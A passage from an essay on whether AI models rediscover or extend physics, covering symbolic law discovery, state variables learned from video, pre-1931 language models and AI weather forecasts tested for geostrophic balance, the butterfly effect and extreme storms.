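where $V_k$ is the spring's energy and $V_g$ the gravitational energy. The program's versions differ from the textbook ones by a factor of 2, which is only a matter of convention.

With a limit of 1,200 trials, the program produced about 90 concepts and 50 general laws on average. The order of discovery varied considerably between runs, and the program still found the important laws when experiments were removed at random.

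Fang and colleagues describe the system as having no prior physical knowledge. Hillar and Sommer's approach suggests otherwise:

| What the programmers supplied | What it contributes to Newtonian mechanics |
| --- | --- |
| Balls, springs and planes as separate objects | The division of the world into bodies |
| A single clock | The same time for everyone |
| Derivatives with respect to time and position | Velocity, acceleration, and force as the slope of an energy |
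| A category for properties that depend on an object alone | Mass and the stiffness of a spring |
| Two forms of law, "this stays constant" and "this equals zero" | Conservation laws and equations of motion |

Feyerabend said that mass in classical physics is a property of the body alone, and AI-Newton has a built-in category for such properties. AI-Newton's data also came from solving Newton's equations.

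The language affects which laws the program can find. It has whole-number powers but no square roots, so the program could not calculate the distance between two bodies from their coordinates. It can still express Newton's gravitational energy, which depends on one over that distance, because the measurements for a ball include a distance as well as its coordinates. Relativity would be harder, because the total energy of colliding bodies is the sum of $\gamma mc^2$ for each one, and $\gamma$ contains a square root. For collisions at half the speed of light, the program could at best write Newton's kinetic energy plus a series of corrections.

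Still, this is much less circular than using a scoring rule that contains Newton's second law, because the programmers supplied no equation of motion and the same language can express many wrong laws. AI-Newton recovered existing theory without extending or correcting it. Its success is good evidence that Newton's laws are easy to find once someone has described the world in terms of bodies, a shared time and fixed properties.

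The program is far from going beyond Newton, as its treatment of mass shows. In some runs it defined mass by how fast a ball oscillates on a spring, which measures inertial mass, while the stretch of a hanging spring measures gravitational mass. The program checks that the two agree and keeps only one. Einstein took the same agreement as a clue that gravity and acceleration are closely related, which led him towards general relativity.

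### Variables from video

Schmidt and Lipson's program started from angles and angular velocities that people had chosen. Lipson later worked with a group at Columbia University that tried to remove this choice as well. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, used only video of nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and a fire. They looked for each system's state variables, the smallest set of numbers that is enough to describe its motion. A pendulum needs two, such as its angle and angular velocity. A single frame of the video contains 49,152 numbers but doesn't show how fast the pendulum is moving.

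Their method has three stages:

1. A network takes two consecutive frames and predicts the next two, passing everything through a shorter list of numbers.
2. An algorithm estimates how many of those numbers can vary independently, by counting how many recorded cases lie within a given distance of each other. If the cases lie on a surface, doubling the distance takes in about four times as many. If they fill four dimensions, it takes in about sixteen times as many.
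3. A second network compresses the list to exactly that many variables.

The method correctly gave four variables for a rigid double pendulum and six for one with an elastic arm. According to Columbia Engineering, the method gave eight for the lava lamp and 24 for the fire, where nobody knows the right answer.

Even here the researchers supplied some knowledge of mechanics by rounding each estimate to the nearest even number, because positions and velocities come in pairs. This rounding suits pendulums, but a follow-up, *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024), lists three variables for the flow of a fluid behind a cylinder.

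Each time the researchers restarted the program, it found the same number of variables, but the variables were different. This is expected, because any reversible re-encoding of a pendulum's angle and velocity predicts the video equally well. Newton's and Kepler's descriptions of an orbit likewise use different sets of four numbers. Chen and colleagues suggest kinetic and potential energy as another pair for the pendulum, although those would not determine which side the pendulum was on.

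Only some of the variables matched known quantities individually, but together they contained more information about those quantities. Chen and colleagues trained a small network to convert the double pendulum's four variables into familiar ones, using known values for 30 per cent of the data. It recovered the angles of the arms to within about 10 degrees, and their angular velocities to within about 90 and 130 degrees per second. These estimates are rough, but clearly better than those from the same conversion applied to four simple weighted sums of the first network's numbers. The four variables therefore came close to determining the familiar quantities, though these were not easy to read from them.

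The 2024 follow-up found that variables without further constraints can be badly disorganised and may jump from one value to another while a pendulum swings smoothly. Requiring the variables to change smoothly produced paths that researchers could analyse, so usable variables again depended partly on a human preference.

The Columbia method predicts video without using or extending existing theory, and without writing down any law. Chen and colleagues left it to later work to translate the variables of complex systems into physics.

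### Sun-centred angles

A restriction can also determine which variables a program uses. In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, Raban Iten and colleagues (2020) gave a network the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from the Earth and trained it to predict those directions at later dates. The network had to store this information in two numbers, each of which could change only by a fixed amount per time step.

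Seen from the Earth, Mars speeds up, slows down and sometimes moves backwards. The angles of the Earth and Mars around the Sun change at a constant rate, if the orbits are treated as circles and the speeds as constant. These angles can be calculated from the two observed directions, because the Earth is inside Mars's orbit and a line of sight to Mars crosses that orbit only once. The network ended up using combinations of these two sun-centred angles.

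The network had therefore recovered Copernicus's arrangement, with help from a rule that favours steady motion. Copernicus had removed Ptolemy's equant because he had a similar preference. The rule would suit real orbits less well, since planets on ellipses move faster when closer to the Sun.

### Whether separate networks reach the same theory

The Columbia variables differed between runs, but the program had to describe only one system at a time. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained many networks from different random starting points on problems in mechanics. As they added more systems to the training data, the networks' theories tended to converge, although the theories sometimes formed separate groups.

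On textbook problems, each network tended towards either a complete Hamiltonian description or a complete Lagrangian one. Physicists regard these as two forms of the same theory, because for such problems they can convert either into the other. On less standard problems, only the Lagrangian description still worked.

This supports the idea that fewer theories fit broader data. But Fu and colleagues used a design that generalises earlier networks built around Hamiltonians and Lagrangians. The networks were selecting among forms that human physicists had developed over two centuries, so their agreement is poor evidence about what a network without those forms would find.

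### Language models that stop before relativity

By contrast, language models that learn only from old texts begin with human physics and may not be able to go beyond it. 张 (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, that several groups tried versions of Hassabis's 1911 test in 2026.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on texts from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of phenomena that had puzzled physicists. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, producing plausible sentences in the style of old physics books without connecting the phenomena.

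Hla also gave the model Einstein's elevator thought experiment, in which a passenger can't tell gravity from acceleration. Since this was one of Einstein's main steps towards general relativity, any success would have been partly Hla's doing.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model with a later cut-off. It has 13 billion weights and learned only from texts published before 1931. Those texts already discuss relativity, so the model can't be used to test whether an AI could discover it. Researchers could instead test whether the model arrives at later ideas, such as those in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

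Levine and colleagues describe such models as free of later knowledge "by construction". This is hard to achieve in practice because archives contain wrong dates and scanning errors. 张 reports that the 1930 model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s correctly. If such a model produced Einstein's equations, researchers would first have to rule out that it had read them.

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models fail such tests because they lack any mechanism for the first step in Einstein's account of discovery, a jump from experience to axioms. He accepts that a modern model could plausibly do the second step, which is to make deductions from those axioms. He adds that very few observations called for a new theory of gravity, so Einstein could not have found it by summarising data.

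The historical argument is convincing, but it doesn't show that language models can't make the jump. A model trained on a limited stock of old texts could fail because it had too little text or computing power. There is also some evidence from mathematics that they can. In May 2026, an AI disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the orbit experiments with Vafa, called this real conceptual progress because the proof introduced some small new abstractions, though he noted that it also drew on ideas already in the literature. But a mathematical conjecture is already an exact statement of the problem, while Einstein had to decide for himself what needed explaining.

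So far these models have neither extended nor corrected physics. If one of them arrived at general relativity, it would probably have used Newton's law of gravitation as a guide. Einstein required his equations to give Newton's law for weak gravity, and used this to fix the constant in them. The same requirement would be useful to a model trained on the physics books of 1911.

### New results from dusty plasmas

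A drawback of rediscovery is that the researchers know the answer in advance. *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* (2023) describes a model trained on data from a real experiment that found things theorists had not predicted. A dusty plasma is an electrically charged gas containing small solid particles, which pick up charge from it. The researchers tracked individual particles and trained neural networks to infer the forces between them, the forces from their surroundings, and each particle's mass and charge.

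Some of the findings confirmed existing theory. Theorists had predicted that the forces between two particles could be non-reciprocal, meaning that the particles need not push on each other equally hard. Newton's third law still holds once the gas is included, because the gas flowing past the particles carries away the missing momentum.

Other findings conflict with standard assumptions. In the usual theory of how the particles charge up, charge is proportional to radius. Mass is proportional to the cube of the radius, so

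$$q \propto m^{1/3}$$

and a particle with eight times the mass should have twice the charge. The measured charges departed from this rule. The model also found that the screening length, which is the distance over which the plasma hides a particle's charge, depends on the size of the particles. The researchers had not expected this.

These results correct a theory about charged dust but leave Newtonian mechanics unchanged. Inferring a force from a particle's path requires a law that connects force with motion, and the researchers also built physical symmetries into the model. Its design included human concepts such as mass, charge and force, so physicists could tell which assumption had failed. The researchers could not explain all the discrepancies, and they noted that charge and screening length also vary with depth in the plasma. Nobody can check whether the old charging rule is a limiting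 case of a new theory until someone develops that theory.

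## Whether AI weather models that outdo physics-based ones obey known physics

Weather forecasting is the clearest case in daily use of learned models outperforming calculations based on human physics. A physics-based forecast starts from Newton's second law applied to air, and from laws for heat and the conservation of mass. A supercomputer solves these equations on a grid and uses rougher formulas for anything smaller than a grid cell, such as a single cloud. Most AI weather models contain none of these equations. They learn from past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its current state, and repeat that step to forecast further ahead.

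### The lead over physics-based forecasts

In a *Nature* paper published in August 2026, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues tested Google DeepMind's hurricane model on storms from 2023 to 2025. On average, the model could forecast a storm's path, strength and size a day or more further ahead than leading operational models could with the same accuracy, so its three-day forecast was about as good as their two-day one. Operational forecasting took about a decade to make its last gain of that size. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by September DeepMind's model was also predicting the tracks of the 2026 season's storms better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts.

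Human physics enters these models through their training data. Stations, balloons and satellites leave large gaps, so most AI models learn from a reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of past weather. Meteorologists make one by running a physics-based model and repeatedly correcting it with observations. The most widely used is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Each forecast also starts from a similar reconstruction of the present weather. Google's latest general model also learns from satellite estimates of rainfall and from station readings, according to *WeatherNext 3*. This makes it somewhat less dependent on physics-based models.

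If an AI forecast obeys a physical law, the network may have learned the law's effects from observations of the atmosphere or from the physics-based model that filled gaps in those observations.

### Wind, pressure and the Earth's rotation

One check uses the relation between wind and pressure. Air accelerates from high pressure towards low, but the Earth's rotation turns it to the right in the northern hemisphere. Far above the ground, the two effects nearly cancel, and the wind blows along the lines of equal pressure. This is geostrophic balance. If the height of a surface of constant pressure changes by $\Delta z$ over a distance $\Delta x$, the balanced wind speed is

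$$V_g = \frac{g}{f}\,\frac{\Delta z}{\Delta x}, \qquad f = 2\Omega\sin\varphi$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $\Omega$ is the Earth's rate of rotation and $\varphi$ is the latitude. At 45 degrees, a drop of 100 metres over 1,000 kilometres gives a wind of about 9.5 metres per second.

Geostrophic balance is a limiting case of Newton's second law that holds when $U/(fL)$ is small, where $U$ is the wind speed and $L$ is the size of the weather system. For a wind of 10 metres per second in a system 1,000 kilometres across, this ratio is about 0.1. In the core of a hurricane it is well above 1, and the balance fails.

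Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tested whether Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei, would restore the balance between wind and pressure after they disturbed it. They started from average winter weather, lowered a pressure surface over the North Pacific by up to 100 metres, and left the wind unchanged. Real weather almost never looks like this, so the network could not have copied the answer from a similar day. After one hour, air was flowing into the low at about 5 metres per second. After three hours, the wind had doubled in speed and turned clockwise, and after six it blew nearly along the lines of equal height. The Earth's rotation turns a pendulum's plane of swing by a quarter turn in about nine hours at that latitude, so the timing was reasonable.

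In Hakim and Masanam's experiments, the effects of local disturbances spread outwards at realistic speeds. They had expected the disturbances to affect the whole globe at once, since nothing in the training prevented it. In another experiment, weak low-pressure systems over the tropical Atlantic stayed weak, while those deeper than about 5 hectopascals grew into hurricanes. When they removed all the moisture from the air, a storm that had intensified before died away. These results are good evidence that the network had learned how one quantity affects another, although Hakim and Masanam did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model to compare the numbers.

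Bonavita (2023), in *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, found that finer details of the same network's forecasts were less realistic. Real winds depart slightly from geostrophic balance, and those departures make air rise and form rain. In Pangu-Weather's forecasts these departures were too weak, and became weaker the further ahead it forecast, so the winds were too close to the limiting case of geostrophic balance. Vertical motion was about 40 per cent weaker than in a physics-based forecast with the same nominal resolution.

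Training probably explains much of this. If a front could be in either of two places, a blurred front between them usually has a smaller average error than a sharp front in the wrong place, so a network trained to minimise average error learns to blur fronts.

More recent models can have the opposite fault. Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model*, studied Bris, a Norwegian AI model with a 2.5-kilometre grid, during a storm that hit the Netherlands in July 2023. Its forecast winds had smaller average errors than those of the physics-based model it learned from, but departed from geostrophic balance much more than they should have, even in calmer areas where the balance ought to hold.

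The cause was fine-grained noise in the pressure field. Geostrophic wind depends on the field's slope, so at that latitude a one-metre error in the difference between neighbouring grid points changes the calculated wind by about 34 metres per second. After Pasquini and colleagues averaged the fields over squares about 30 kilometres wide, the forecasts came close to the expected balance, so the network had the relation roughly right at large scales but not at small ones.

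How a network is scored in training affects such faults. *FastNet* (2025) describes a model whose geostrophic winds contained honeycomb patterns, which faded when its developers included slopes in the score. But a network can also learn a relation that its score does not directly reward. Alet, Price and colleagues introduced DeepMind's FGN in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025). FGN is scored separately on each variable at each location, yet *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) found that it linked strong winds to low pressure in tropical cyclones about as well as GenCast, a model trained on the joint pattern.

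### The growth of tiny errors

The other check concerns the butterfly effect. If errors in the starting data doubled every day whatever their size, halving them would always add another day of useful forecasts, and forecasts could in principle reach indefinitely far ahead. In physics-based simulations, very small errors grow much faster than large ones, mainly in storm clouds, and then spread to larger scales, so each halving adds less time than the last. If the gains were a day, then half a day, then a quarter, and so on, they would never add up to more than two days. Meteorologists put the overall limit at about two weeks.

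Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, found that tiny errors did not grow quickly in an AI model, which would imply that weather is predictable without limit. But errors as large as those in today's starting data grew at roughly the right rate.

Newer designs have not solved the problem. In a 2026 follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig ran six AI models five times each from starting points that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. In a physics-based model with a 2.5-kilometre grid, the variance between the runs grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora showed no such burst. Some of the others did, but the growth was spread evenly over the globe instead of following the rain. In two models, the growth disappeared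 when Selz and Craig switched from graphics chips to ordinary processors, so it came from rounding errors.

One of the six, NeuralGCM, uses conventional equations for large-scale air flow and a neural network only for smaller processes. It also failed, so building Newton's laws into part of a model does not guarantee that the model will obey all of their consequences.

The equations did help in another test. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four models that produce a range of possible forecasts. In the atmosphere, energy tends to pass from smaller eddies to larger ones. The three purely learned models had realistic amounts of energy at each scale but did not transfer it correctly to larger scales, and in two of them it built up in small eddies. The fourth, a version of NeuralGCM, transferred energy most realistically, although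 it had too little at small scales. All the runs began on the same date, so the details may differ under other weather conditions.

### Forecasts of the past

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for both the missing butterfly effect and the accuracy of AI forecasts in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. They trained networks to run the weather backwards, which should be almost impossible because friction and mixing smooth out differences, and reversing that smoothing amplifies any error. For example, a ripple in temperature with wavenumber $k$ fades as $e^{-\kappa k^2t}$, where $\kappa$ measures how quickly heat spreads. Run backwards, the ripple grows as $e^{+\kappa k^2t}$, and the finest ripples (those with the largest $k$) grow fastest.

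A network trained on ERA5 could "predict" the weather up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which leaves out the small, fast processes that make errors grow rapidly. The network learns the average effect of these processes on large-scale weather without learning the processes themselves.

They tested the idea on a simple mathematical system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast well, could run backwards and had no butterfly effect. Networks given the full data behaved much more like the original system, in that tiny errors grew quickly and backward runs blew up, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of the first group.

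Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. The version that moves ahead 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days and has no butterfly effect. The one-hour version has something like a butterfly effect but gives useful forecasts for only 2 days. This comparison is harder to interpret, because the one-hour version has to run 24 times to cover a day, and its errors accumulate as it reuses its own output.

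Selz and Craig suspected that errors in reanalysis data were the cause. Those errors cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect was also missing from networks that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained on purely simulated weather, which has no such errors.

A network can therefore predict large-scale weather better by containing less of the underlying physics. The diffusion equation similarly leaves out individual particles. Nobody can run the real atmosphere twice with a tiny change, and the evidence for the butterfly effect comes mostly from theory and physics-based simulations, so it would be too strong to call its absence from a network a failure to recover a tested result. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that differing from such a simulation does not make an AI model wrong.

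### Storms beyond the training data

The same equations of motion govern weak and strong storms, so a network that had learned them should be able to forecast storms stronger than any it had seen. Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and others published a test of this in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. ECOticias reports that an AI model trained without strong hurricanes could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms. In a 2026 comparison that Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite, Zhongwei Zhang and others found that physics-based models forecast record-breaking extremes better than AI models did.

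These results suggest that the networks have learned regularities that work within the range of their training data, rather than the general law. But these regularities are not tied to particular places. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point to evidence that a network can forecast an extreme event that is new to one region if it has learned from similar events elsewhere.

AI models can also underestimate peak winds in ordinary use. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* found this problem in both FGN and GenCast, and ECMWF has developed a correction for its own AI model. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* gives the example of Hurricane Fausto in July 2026, for which the uncorrected forecasts stayed too weak while the corrected ones closely followed the storm's strengthening. DeepMind's hurricane model, which learned from a database of past cyclones, does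 well on intensity. Its success is compatible with the withheld-storm result, since an average over three years of storms is little evidence of how the model would handle a storm stronger than any in the database.

### Better forecasts and the laws of motion

A physics-based forecast solves the equations only approximately, with coarse grid cells, rough formulas for clouds and imperfect starting data. An AI model can beat it by making up for those weaknesses, even if the equations are exactly right, so the success of AI forecasts is not evidence against Newton's second law. AI weather models are therefore not successors to Newtonian mechanics in Post's sense, and they cannot settle whether a successor would have to contain it. They show that a model can predict better than the best available calculation from a theory while reproducing only some of the theory's consequences.

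Meteorologists now use each kind of model where it does better, much as Laudan thought scientists would. Selz and Craig see no sign that the missing butterfly effect harms daily forecasts, but they trust conventional models more for studying the limits of prediction.

All of these tests examine a network's behaviour from outside. To find out whether it calculates with physical quantities, researchers have to examine its internal numbers, and linear probes have the same weakness there as in the orbit experiments. Bonavita worked out Pangu-Weather's vertical motion by adding and subtracting horizontal winds at neighbouring points. A probe could do the same with an unprocessed copy of the input, so recovering vertical motion this way would not show that the network itself calculates it.

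Potential vorticity would be a better quantity to look for inside a network. It is roughly the spin of a layer of air multiplied by how strongly the layer resists vertical mixing, and each parcel of air keeps the same value unless friction or heating changes it. Because it is a product, no weighted sum of winds and temperatures can reproduce it in general. If researchers found it, they could alter it and check whether the forecast winds changed as the equations predict.
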